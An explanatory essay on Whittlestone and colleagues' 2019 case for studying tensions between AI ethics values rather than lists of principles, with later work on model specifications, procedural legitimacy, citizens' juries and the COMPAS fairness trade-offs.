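# Whittlestone and colleagues' four tensions in AI ethics

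## Why did the authors think lists of principles were not enough?

AI ethics, as a practical field, develops frameworks and guidelines for using artificial intelligence responsibly. By 2019 its most visible products were lists of principles, such as that AI should be fair, respect privacy or serve the common good. That year a group at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence urged the field to turn to the conflicts that arise when people try to act on these principles. They highlighted four: between accuracy and fairness, personalisation and solidarity, quality of services and privacy, and convenience and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's own life plans through one's own capacities).

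The argument appears in two texts from 2019. *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, by Jess Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave, sets out a roadmap for research. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, a six-page companion paper that the same group without Dihal wrote for a conference that January, argues in more detail against stopping at principles.

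The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, commissioned the roadmap to inform the programme of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The foundation had recently set up the institute as an independent research body that aims to make data and AI work for people and society. The authors reviewed more than 100 academic papers, from computer science to law and philosophy, along with policy documents from several continents and some widely cited news articles. They also held three workshops, each with at least twenty experts, and a series of smaller discussions. This is a fair basis for mapping an expert debate but a weaker one for judging what everyone else thinks, since the literature review covered only work in English and the authors themselves name the lack of evidence on public views as one of the field's main gaps.

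### The wave of principles

Many groups published lists of AI principles in 2017 and 2018. A 2017 conference on beneficial AI produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which several thousand researchers and others signed. The US arm of the Association for Computing Machinery issued seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability that year, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the drafters of the Montreal Declaration and the IEEE, a professional and standards body for engineers, published theirs too. In 2018 the Partnership on AI, whose members include many of the largest technology companies, published its "tenets", a House of Lords select committee set out five principles, and Google released its own list. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, put the total at 84 initiatives or more.

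Some of the Cambridge authors had themselves helped to develop the Asilomar principles, some had given evidence to the Lords committee or worked on the IEEE's initiative, and their centre belonged to the Partnership on AI.

Whittlestone and colleagues found that the lists overlapped heavily, but they were unsure why. The overlap might reflect a deep consensus, with many groups independently reaching the same view of what matters, or the groups might simply have read the same papers and built on one another's drafts. If the groups agreed independently, the overlap would be some evidence that the lists capture values people really share, but if they copied, it would be very little.

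Whittlestone and colleagues thought principles were useful. They wrote that a short list condenses a complicated subject into a few points that people from different fields can understand and endorse. It can also give values more weight inside institutions, reassure the public about what researchers and companies have committed to, and provide a starting point for professional codes, standards and regulation. But they argued that a principle must also help someone decide what to do in a particular case, and that most published principles could not.

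### What medicine had already learned

Much of the argument comes from a dispute in medical ethics over principlism, the approach of guiding decisions by a short list of general principles. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built the best-known version, which has four principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. When Josh Cowls and Luciano Floridi condensed the AI lists in 2018, they arrived at the same four plus "explicability", which covers whether people can understand an AI system and hold someone to account for it.

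Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected in 1990 that a principle such as justice contains no account of what is just. They argued that each person who applies it has to supply their own, and that using the same word hides disagreements about what is just. Others went further and argued that people should give principles no weight and consider only the details of each case. A more moderate group wanted to interpret principles alongside well-understood "paradigm" cases.

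Whittlestone and colleagues drew on a concession by principlism's defenders. Beauchamp and Childress accept that their four principles do not settle cases on their own. People must also specify what each principle requires in a given setting and balance the principles when they conflict. The AI lists mostly offered neither specification nor balancing.

One problem is that the principles are too general. All the lists contain some version of using AI for "social good" or "the benefit of humanity". Almost anyone can agree to these phrases because doing so commits them to almost nothing, and people with opposed politics can all sincerely claim to be working for humanity's benefit. Such principles are useful as a checklist of things to consider, but they give an engineer no reason to build one system rather than another.

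Whittlestone and colleagues give the industry's refusal to work on autonomous weapons as a contrasting example. The Future of Life Institute (2018), which organised one such pledge, reported that over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders can check a promise like that, but the authors acknowledge that it applies to one sector and that many people disagree with it.

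Google's record since then shows that a specific principle can make a change of policy easy to see without preventing it. Google's *AI Principles* originally listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. In February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), the company removed that vow and another on surveillance. The post announcing the new version, which Demis Hassabis, a signatory of the 2018 pledge, co-wrote, appeals to "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for "any lawful government purpose". An anonymous source in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* described an understanding that this should exclude autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, but that word leaves room for most of what the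 old wording ruled out.

Principles can conflict. The Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a medical algorithm that diagnoses a condition more accurately than doctors do, and might save lives, but cannot explain itself in that way. If its benefits are large and its accuracy reliable, everyone who uses it might agree that it is worth having, but the committee's rule would still forbid it. In terms of the five principles, beneficence conflicts with explicability here, and the rule makes no allowance for that.

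The Lords' principle is far more specific than "the benefit of humanity" but still leads to conflict, so making a principle narrower does not prevent the problem. A narrow rule without exceptions may even cause more conflict. Whittlestone and colleagues worry that, in practice, standards written this way will demand the impossible, or that a regulation protecting one value will damage another without anyone noticing.

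Most of the words on the lists are open to interpretation. Whether the diagnostic algorithm fails the Lords' test, for example, depends on what counts as a "full and satisfactory" explanation. In the roadmap, Whittlestone and colleagues ask what would make an algorithm for healthcare decisions fair. On one view, it should produce equal outcomes for all groups of patients. On another, it should do the best it can for the worst-off group, even if the gaps between groups widen. A third view separates bad luck from free choice, which requires deciding whether smoking or obesity is a free choice. A libertarian and a social democrat who disagree about this cannot settle it by looking up a definition, because they want different things from justice.

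People may also agree about what two values mean and still rank them differently. The companion paper suggests that more individualist cultures may put more weight on personal privacy than collectivist ones. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers some survey evidence of such differences within a single country. It analyses the choices of 1,649 US adults in ten scenarios, one for each pairing of safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user who has had a bad day at work asks an AI system for a resignation letter, effective immediately. The system can first discuss savings and health insurance with the user, which the researchers count as helpfulness, or write the letter as asked, which they count as autonomy. Participants saw each scenario twice with the options swapped, and only consistent choices counted.

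| Value ranked first | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% |
| Honesty | 22.6% |
| Autonomy | 19.2% |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% |
| Equity | 7.6% |

All five values would fit on any list of AI principles, but no value comes first for more than a third of people. The preferences are often mild. Among people who put safety first, its average lead over their next value was only 0.079, where the five weights add up to one. Each pair of values had only one scenario, so some of the result may also reflect the particular stories. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 23 AI models and found none that ranked autonomy or helpfulness first, so users get somebody's weighting of the values whether or not anyone has debated it.

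The authors had a similar worry about where vague agreement leads. They concluded that lists of principles can look like the outcome of a serious debate about how to develop AI when they actually put that debate off. In *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, the Nuffield Foundation's announcement of the roadmap, Cave added that principles might distract from "measures with real bite, like regulation".

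### Seger's defence of principles

In 2022 Elizabeth Seger responded to this kind of criticism. She accepted that turning principles into rules is slow and contentious, and that companies can use principles for show. But she thought critics such as Mittelstadt, and Clouser and Gert before him, had judged principles only as a starting point for rules, when principles also serve to shape a profession's culture.

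Seger's main example is "do no harm". The principle surprises no medical student, and it does not settle whether a doctor may assist a suicide. But hearing it constantly affects how doctors see their work, and a doctor who openly disregarded it would risk rejection by colleagues. Respect for patient autonomy was less obvious when it was introduced, because doctors had worked by something closer to "doctor knows best". Seger thinks fairness or transparency could similarly influence a developer culture that prizes efficiency and scale. Culture also guides people where no rule applies and affects how they follow the rules that exist. For example, a doctor who cares about autonomy makes sure the patient understands, rather than just getting the consent form signed. Seger therefore wanted both principles and enforceable regulation.

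Her reply is strongest against the objection that principles are too general. If a principle is meant to make developers habitually ask who might be excluded or harmed, it matters little that the principle is broad. Whittlestone and colleagues had partly conceded this when they credited principles with spreading commitment to shared values.

It does less for the diagnostic algorithm. A developer who has absorbed both beneficence and explicability will notice sooner that they conflict, and will probably take the conflict more seriously, but still has to choose between them. The effect on interpretation could go either way. Seger wants a profession to discuss and debate its principles constantly, which would reveal conflicting interpretations of "fairness", but a shared vocabulary can also let people keep assuming they agree.

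AI development may also lack a profession for principles to shape. Mittelstadt had argued that principles work in medicine because the field has a common aim in the patient's health, legal duties to put the patient first, centuries of argument about what a good doctor is, and licensing boards that can punish. AI developers come from many disciplines, and those in private companies answer chiefly to shareholders. Google's history offers evidence on both sides. After employees protested against a Pentagon project, the company left it and published its principles, which looks like the influence of a professional culture. Seven years later, the company changed its position on weapons, and there was no equivalent of a medical board to prevent it.

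### A test on AI developers' own principles

Since 2019, AI companies have begun to use principles more directly. They write long documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how a model should behave, and they train models on them. Researchers can now test the objections by checking whether a written set of principles settles a case.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in ordinary use. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that nobody could answer without favouring one value over the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic,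 OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers then scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and used the spread of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests.

That figure might only mean that companies want different things. The results for five OpenAI models are more telling, because those models share one published specification. Three AI judges read the specification and voted on whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues take these joint failures as a sign of a problem in the specification, because if five quite different answers all break its rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

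The cases they examined by hand match the older objections rather well:

- One principle tells the model to assume the user's best intentions, while others restrict risky information. For a request that could come from a legitimate researcher, answering breaches one and refusing breaches the other.
- Asked about help with building self-defence tools, some models refused and offered safe alternatives, while others just refused. The judges passed both, because the specification is too general to separate a good answer from a poor one.
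- A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's outline because it contained nothing false. Another rejected it because leaving out established science is itself inaccurate.

Disagreements like the last were common. Any two judges agreed on roughly 70% of verdicts. Their overall Fleiss' kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42.

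The researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the percentages don't measure how often a specification fails in everyday use. All five models could share a training fault unrelated to the document, and the judges were also language models. In a random sample of these scenarios, all five answers still passed 76.1% of the time. Detailed principles evidently rule out much less than a sceptic might expect, though a pass can mean only that the document gave no guidance, as in the self-defence case.

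Evidence from training data supports this view. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), Buyl and colleagues found that in a large share of the examples used to train models on principles, either the principles conflict or none of them decides the matter. Annotators disagreed even over some examples where every relevant principle favoured the same answer. In all these cases, a person or a model is exercising discretion. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the complaint more bluntly, saying that a constitution with both "be helpful" and "be harmless" in it has stated a conflict "as though stating it resolves it".

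### From principles to tensions

The Cambridge authors proposed studying the conflicts between values instead. They call such a conflict a tension, which they define as a clash between important values or goals in which it appears necessary to give up some of one to get more of the other. They say "appears" because the term covers conflicts that better technology or more time could remove as well as those that nothing can. Tensions also arise from particular uses of technology. Efficiency and privacy don't conflict in the abstract, for example, but they may conflict in a service that needs a lot of data.

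Focusing on tensions puts the method between the two camps in medical ethics. A tension is more concrete than a principle because finding one requires looking at real applications. It is also more general than a single case because the same conflict arises in hospitals, courts and insurance, and lessons from one can inform standards for the next.

The roadmap gives eight examples of tensions but concentrates on four, which the authors chose because they arise across many sectors and touch basic ethical and political ideals. The authors did not think a complete list was possible. Each tension is between a benefit of the technology and a value it may threaten, and the roadmap sorts the threatened values into ideals for society and for individual life.

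| Good offered by the technology | Value in tension with it | Type of value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fairness | Societal |
| Personalisation | Solidarity | Societal |
| Quality and efficiency of services | Informational autonomy (control over information about oneself) | Individual |
| Convenience | Self-actualisation | Individual |

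## How do the authors propose to resolve a tension?

Whittlestone and colleagues expected others to find tensions beyond their four, so they also set out a method. A researcher finds a tension, works out what kind of conflict it is, and either accepts a trade-off or recommends holding the technology back until there is a better option.

### Finding a tension

The search for tensions begins with a list of values that people want a technology to respect. For each value, the researcher asks what would get in its way in practice, and whether using the technology to serve it would undermine another value on the list. The authors wanted different groups to repeat the exercise, since each will notice different conflicts, and to keep repeating it as technology and people's priorities change.

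They also suggested three "lenses" for spotting conflicts that are easy to miss. The first is to look for winners and losers. A predictive algorithm in a hospital may improve results for patients overall but worsen them for a minority on whom its developers had little data. The second is to compare the short term with the long term. Faster innovation benefits people alive today, but it may leave too little time to make advanced systems safe. The third is to compare local effects with global ones. A healthcare algorithm that considers only the individual patient might advise against a vaccination, perhaps because most other people are already vaccinated. If everyone received and followed that advice, the disease would spread.

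### Three kinds of conflict

In a true dilemma, the conflict lies in the values themselves, so no arrangement can satisfy both. The authors give the example of Antigone, who in Greek tragedy has a duty to bury her dead brother and a duty to obey the king, who has forbidden it. They think automation will sometimes present a choice like this, because it may be impossible to introduce a technology without devaluing the human skill it replaces.

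A dilemma in practice exists only because of current limits on technology, time or money. For example, the most accurate algorithms tend to be complex and therefore hard to understand, so accuracy and transparency often conflict. But an algorithm can in principle be both accurate and understandable, and by 2019 researchers were developing methods that made models more transparent without making them less accurate. In the companion paper, Whittlestone and colleagues say that awareness of the conflict motivated some of that research.

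A false dilemma only looks like a hard choice. For example, a company might claim that its customers have to give up privacy even though it hasn't properly studied whether it could reach its goals some other way.

The line between a dilemma in practice and a false one is less clear than the names suggest. The authors say a dilemma can be false because people have the option of waiting for better technology. A hospital that needs a diagnostic tool this winter may therefore face a dilemma in practice, while a hospital that can wait two years for the same tool faces a false one. The classification depends partly on how urgent the need is, and a company that profits from an early launch has a reason to call it urgent. The authors add in a footnote that a single case may contain all three kinds of conflict when one considers the values of each person involved separately.

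Classifying a tension also requires technical evidence. The authors imagine the UK's health department writing guidelines on how interpretable medical algorithms must be. Its officials would need to know which models can analyse a scan, how interpretable each one is, and how much less accurate the more interpretable ones are. They would also need to know how much harm a loss of accuracy would do in each use, since a wrong diagnosis can be fatal, and whether there are other ways to check that the algorithm is reliable.

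### Deploying or waiting

A true dilemma forces a trade-off, so someone has to judge, for example, how much risk to privacy is acceptable for better disease screening. In a dilemma in practice, an institution can use the technology as it is and sacrifice some of one value, but it then has to justify that sacrifice as it would in a true dilemma. Or it can hold the technology back and invest in research on how to serve both values.

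The authors see this choice as a tension of its own, between the short term and the long term. If a hospital waits for a more transparent diagnostic tool, patients whom the current tool would have helped go without it. If the hospital doesn't wait, it accepts a sacrifice that a few years of research might have made unnecessary. It can also use the current tool under an agreed trade-off while funding work on a better one. But people can identify a dilemma as practical without knowing how long to wait, and they will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the original values.

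### The case against relying on cost-benefit analysis

Governments and businesses usually settle trade-offs by cost-benefit analysis. They convert every cost and benefit of a policy into one unit, such as money or well-being, and recommend the policy if the benefits are larger. The authors accept that this is transparent and can produce useful data, but they give three reasons not to rely on it alone:

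- It is technocratic, and no technical process can replace human judgement, protest and consensus-building when ideals conflict.
- Values are vague and hard to quantify, so the numbers can hide controversial value judgements.
- Putting an economic value on something can change how people feel about it. The authors think this helps explain why cost-benefit analysis of environmental goods is so controversial.

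A defender could reply that any decision gives some weight to each value, and that writing the weights down is more honest. This is a fair objection to anyone who refuses to count at all, but the authors want the figures as one input to a discussion. Their second reason matters more for some of the four tensions than for others, because analysts can at least count wrong diagnoses but have no obvious unit for solidarity or self-actualisation.

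### Public deliberation and its limits

The authors recommend public deliberation, in which experts and moderators guide small groups of citizens through a controversy. Citizens can know how a technology affects their lives without understanding how it works. Everyone with a stake should have a voice, and participants should look for trade-offs that respect the rights of those affected. The result may be imperfect, but people should be able to defend it in public.

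An obvious objection is that this approach specifies who should decide but not what they should decide, and people may still disagree after discussion. The authors partly concede this. They cite evidence that groups who reflect on what they care about can reduce conflict and reach compromises, but they describe learning the public's values as one part of a more complex political process. The companion paper acknowledges that some disagreements may never be fully resolved.

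Two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 give an idea of how much disagreement can remain. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that each jury's 18 members spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, B was as accurate as the expert and partly explained them, and C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

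| Use of AI | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical cases, nearly everyone chose a system that the House of Lords committee's rule on explanations would have forbidden. One Coventry group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not what order the balls came up in. Jurors cared more about explanations in the other two cases, partly because explanations can help people improve their prospects and help others find bias in the system.

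So the objection holds for only some tensions. After deliberating, the jurors nearly agreed on medicine but split three ways on criminal justice. On recruitment, both juries heard the same presentations, but the Manchester jurors divided equally between the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. The groups were small, and the organisers chose accuracy levels for clarity rather than realism, so the votes are weak evidence of what the British public wants, but better evidence that people can deliberate carefully and still not reach a decision.

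### Right decisions and legitimate decisions

Nyrup, one of the Cambridge authors, later gave a fuller answer to the objection in *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (2021). He drew on public health ethics, which has long dealt with decisions that affect whole populations, and modelled his answer on "accountability for reasonableness", which Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing healthcare. In rationing, many people agree that the patients with the greatest need deserve some priority even if total health suffers, but there is little consensus on how much.

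The approach separates right decisions, which are morally correct, from legitimate ones, which a person or procedure with the proper authority made in an appropriate way. Someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate while believing the defendant should have been convicted. A dictator who donates food during a famine does the right thing without any legitimate authority. Rightness and legitimacy are still connected, because a procedure that keeps producing abhorrent results gives people reason to doubt its legitimacy.

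Nyrup uses the dispute over Covid-19 contact-tracing apps as an example of a disagreement that principles cannot settle. Some governments wanted to collect the data centrally so that researchers could also use it to learn about the pandemic. Legal and security experts objected that this put people's privacy at risk. Both sides could say they wanted technology to do good, but they disagreed about how much privacy matters to a good life.

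Doctors usually handle trade-offs through informed consent, explaining the options and letting the patient choose. Nyrup argues that this works only when the trade-off is between one patient's own values. A contact-tracing app is useful only if enough people take part, so those who refuse affect everyone else's protection. People who share their data also affect those who refuse, because developers can use the shared data to train algorithms that infer highly personal facts about those who refused. Requiring everyone's consent would let one person deny everyone else a large benefit.

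Nyrup does not think a simple majority should decide, because some groups have good reasons to value privacy more than most people do. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists initially resisted the reporting of infections by name, because homophobia made a leak more dangerous for them than for people with other diseases. He says the people deciding need not side with such groups but must respond to their reasons.

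Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for a legitimate procedure. Nyrup does not take the contact-tracing dispute through them himself, but they suggest what a health ministry that favoured a central database would have to do:

- Publicity means that the public can see the reasons for a decision. The ministry would publish what it hoped to learn from the data, how it had estimated the risk of a breach, and why it had rejected designs that keep the data on people's phones.
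- Relevance means that the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms everyone could justify to each other, would accept as bearing on the decision. Slowing the epidemic would count, and so would a community's history of surveillance. A contractor's wish to own a valuable dataset would not.
- Revision and appeals means that people can challenge the decision when new evidence or arguments appear. The ministry would have to reconsider if few people installed the app or if someone found a security flaw.
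- Enforcement means that some form of regulation, voluntary or public, ensures that the other three conditions hold. For example, a data protection regulator could order the ministry to publish its reasons.

An opponent of the central database could lose this argument and still think the decision is wrong, yet have reason to accept it. But another ministry could meet the same four conditions and decide to keep the data on phones, so Nyrup's approach does not determine which design to choose. He thinks people are unlikely to agree on any rule precise enough to do that, and he allows a vote if they still disagree after deliberating. This is a good answer to the complaint that disagreement will persist, but it is less help to an official who wants to know how much privacy a given public health benefit is worth.

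The relevance condition also brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to decide which reasons a fair-minded person would accept. Nyrup acknowledges this and suggests starting from the existing lists of principles, but warns that they rarely include values from outside liberal political thought, such as solidarity, belonging or emancipation. Public health ethicists have proposed further conditions that require decision-makers to hear from everyone affected and to reduce differences of knowledge and power. These would make the procedure fairer but probably slower, which matters in an epidemic.

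### What others built on the idea

Much of the later work treated tensions as an engineering problem. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), by Sanderson, Douglas and Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compiles ten interactions between accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Some are not conflicts. For instance, being open about how a system works can expose unfairness and create pressure to fix it. Others depend on the circumstances. Training a model to resist deliberate attacks tends to reduce its accuracy when training data is plentiful but can increase it when data is scarce. Some involve a third value, as when adding noise to data to protect privacy reduces accuracy only slightly overall but much more for minorities.

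The catalogue shows that two values on a list do not necessarily conflict. But the researchers chose aspects whose interactions had already been studied, and left out accountability partly because it is hard to quantify. The catalogue also omits solidarity and self-actualisation.

In a follow-up, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compared five ways of handling a trade-off.

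| Approach | What developers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant aspect | Choose the most pressing value and let it win | Leaves no room for balance |
| Risk reduction | Infringe one value to make a failure less likely, then add safeguards | Depends on uncertain risk estimates and brings ethics in late |
| Requirements engineering | Chart how each possible model and type of data affects each value | Charts become complicated for larger systems |
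| Quantitative ranking | Score each solution on several characteristics, then weight and add the scores | Some values are hard to score |
| Principlism | Specify the principles, then balance them under six conditions | Different developers can reach different answers |

They illustrate the charting method with a bank that identifies customers by voice. A deep neural network raises accuracy by 5% but is harder to explain than an older type of model, and adding images of customers' faces raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. The chart shows how much explainability or privacy the bank would give up for accuracy, but not whether it should. Quantitative ranking gives an answer, but it has the problem the Cambridge authors saw in cost-benefit analysis. The CSIRO group itself remarks that it is hard to express a degree of egalitarianism as a precise number.

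One of principlism's six conditions is that no morally preferable alternative exists, which works as a test for false dilemmas. The CSIRO group concluded that no single approach suits every case. They proposed that developers look for tensions at the start of a project, prioritise or weight the values using one or more of the five approaches, and document their reasons. Documentation partly meets Nyrup's publicity condition, at least if people outside the company can read it. But the proposal leaves most of the weighing to developers, and the group did not test whether it improves their decisions.

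Military AI is a harder setting for public deliberation. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, argue that even writing guidance involves trade-offs, which they find in five areas:

- how finely to divide a system's life cycle into stages
- whom to involve
- what accountability is for
- what to audit
- how to make systems transparent and traceable

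Involving more people brings in more perspectives but makes it harder to involve them meaningfully. People also need information to discuss a case properly, but defence organisations keep much of it secret. This secrecy would also make Nyrup's publicity condition difficult to meet.

As a partial solution, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* that an independent ethics board decide which principle takes precedence under which conditions. The board would include experts, the military, technology providers and representatives of civil society. It might tolerate some lack of transparency in a supply system but very little in a weapon, where a failure does more harm. Its decisions would give developers more direction than a fair procedure alone. The researchers give examples of requirements a board might issue, but these are hypothetical.

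Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, teach people to identify tensions as the last of four skills, after spotting ethical issues, linking them to standard requirements and choosing measures to address them. Between April and October 2026 they ran eleven pilot sessions for 432 people, including engineers, students, policymakers and members of research ethics committees. Participants often struggled to articulate tensions. Limiting each group to about eight measures helped, because people who could choose dozens had little reason to notice that one measure weakened another. Some groups reached a consensus and others did not, and the trainers advise leaving such disagreements open.

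That is useful evidence about how hard the Cambridge authors' first step is, but Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what participants learned. They leave for future work the question of whether the training helps people address ethical issues when designing real systems. No one in this line of work has yet shown that naming tensions leads to better decisions. There is a little more evidence on principles. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues, in which reading a code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how software students and professional developers answered a survey. Researchers could run a similar experiment that gives one group a list of principles and another an analysis of the tension, but they would first have to agree on which decisions count as better.

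## When do accuracy and personalisation threaten fairness and solidarity?

### The bail example

Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and fairness with a hypothetical algorithm that a jurisdiction uses in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The algorithm is highly accurate on average. But among people who do not reoffend, black defendants are almost twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The algorithm's maker keeps its workings secret, and they are too complex for anyone to understand, so defendants have little chance of challenging the result.

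The disparity comes from COMPAS, a real tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
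| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The real tool was much less accurate than the hypothetical one. By ProPublica's counts, it was wrong about 35% of defendants.

*Response to ProPublica*, by Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objects that the error rates don't account for a difference in base rates (the share of each group that reoffends). In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The company preferred to ask whether a high score meant the same thing for both groups, and the last row of the table shows that it roughly did.

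ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake raised the measured overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A will reoffend, but only 20% of group B will. In each group, the tool flags 70% of those who will reoffend, and 70% of those it flags do reoffend.

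| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as the company wanted, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

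False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × share of reoffenders flagged

Here p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each, only the term with p can differ. That term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which accounts for the fourfold gap.

The gap matters because courts may punish or detain people based on a flag. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, people who did not reoffend would serve an average of nine extra days in group A and just over two in group B.

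The court could lower the cut-off for group B until its false positive rate also reached 30%. If the tool still caught only 140 reoffenders in group B, it would flag 240 people who would not reoffend, so only 37% of those flagged would go on to reoffend. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for group B, which would mean treating people with the same result differently.

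Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities. They asked for three things:

- Among people with a given score, the same share reoffends in each group, and the score states that share correctly.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- People who will not reoffend have the same average score in each group.

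A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so replacing the algorithm with a judge who estimates risks would not avoid the problem.

The bail example is therefore mainly a conflict between two measures of fairness. Whittlestone and colleagues recognise in their companion paper that such a tension can lie within a single principle. More accuracy would help. If the tool caught 90% of reoffenders and 90% of the people it flagged reoffended, the false positive rates would fall to 10% and 2.5%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer people would suffer from the tool's mistakes.

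As long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, this part of the tension is a true dilemma, and a court has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. The secrecy in the example looks more like a false dilemma, because a jurisdiction could refuse to buy a tool whose maker will not disclose how it works.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Whether making a model fairer also makes it less accurate is a separate, empirical question. Requiring fairness rules out some models, so it can't produce a model more accurate than the most accurate one already available. But developers can often build many models that are almost equally accurate, and some may be much fairer than others.

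How much accuracy a tool must give up to be fair depends heavily on the measure of fairness. Demographic parity requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. A perfect tool would fail this test because it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If it flagged 35% of each group instead, it would miss 150 reoffenders in A and flag 150 harmless people in B. These 300 mistakes among 2,000 people would lower its accuracy from 100% to 85%. But a perfect tool would lose no accuracy under a rule that it must catch the same share of reoffenders in each group.

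In tests on standard research datasets, making a model fairer usually reduces its accuracy. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy generally fell as fairness rose on all four datasets, but the size of the drop depended on the dataset and the measure. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), halving unfairness on an income dataset reduced accuracy by only 2%. On the COMPAS data, small improvements in fairness could reduce accuracy by nearly a third, although some models became up to 33% fairer on a measure of group fairness with hardly any loss of accuracy.

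Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to farm lending, of a common fix that gives each group its own cut-off score. The fix reduced the disparity between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially large, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially very small. An organisation that applies such a fix without first measuring the disparity could make its model less fair.

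Work on practical problems has found smaller losses of accuracy from making models fairer. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four cases in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people, schools or properties. In one, a Kansas county could offer mental health outreach to up to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. Among people at risk, the original model was about 50% more likely to identify those who were white. The researchers adjusted the cut-offs to equalise such rates between groups, then tested the models on later data. Across the four cases, the proportion of selections that were correct changed by no more than one percentage point.

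This is good evidence that fairness can require little loss of accuracy, but all four cases involved giving help. In such programmes the main worry is missing someone in need, whereas in bail decisions it is detaining someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers also chose a kind of fairness that a perfect model would satisfy without losing accuracy, so their result does not contradict the larger losses under demographic parity.

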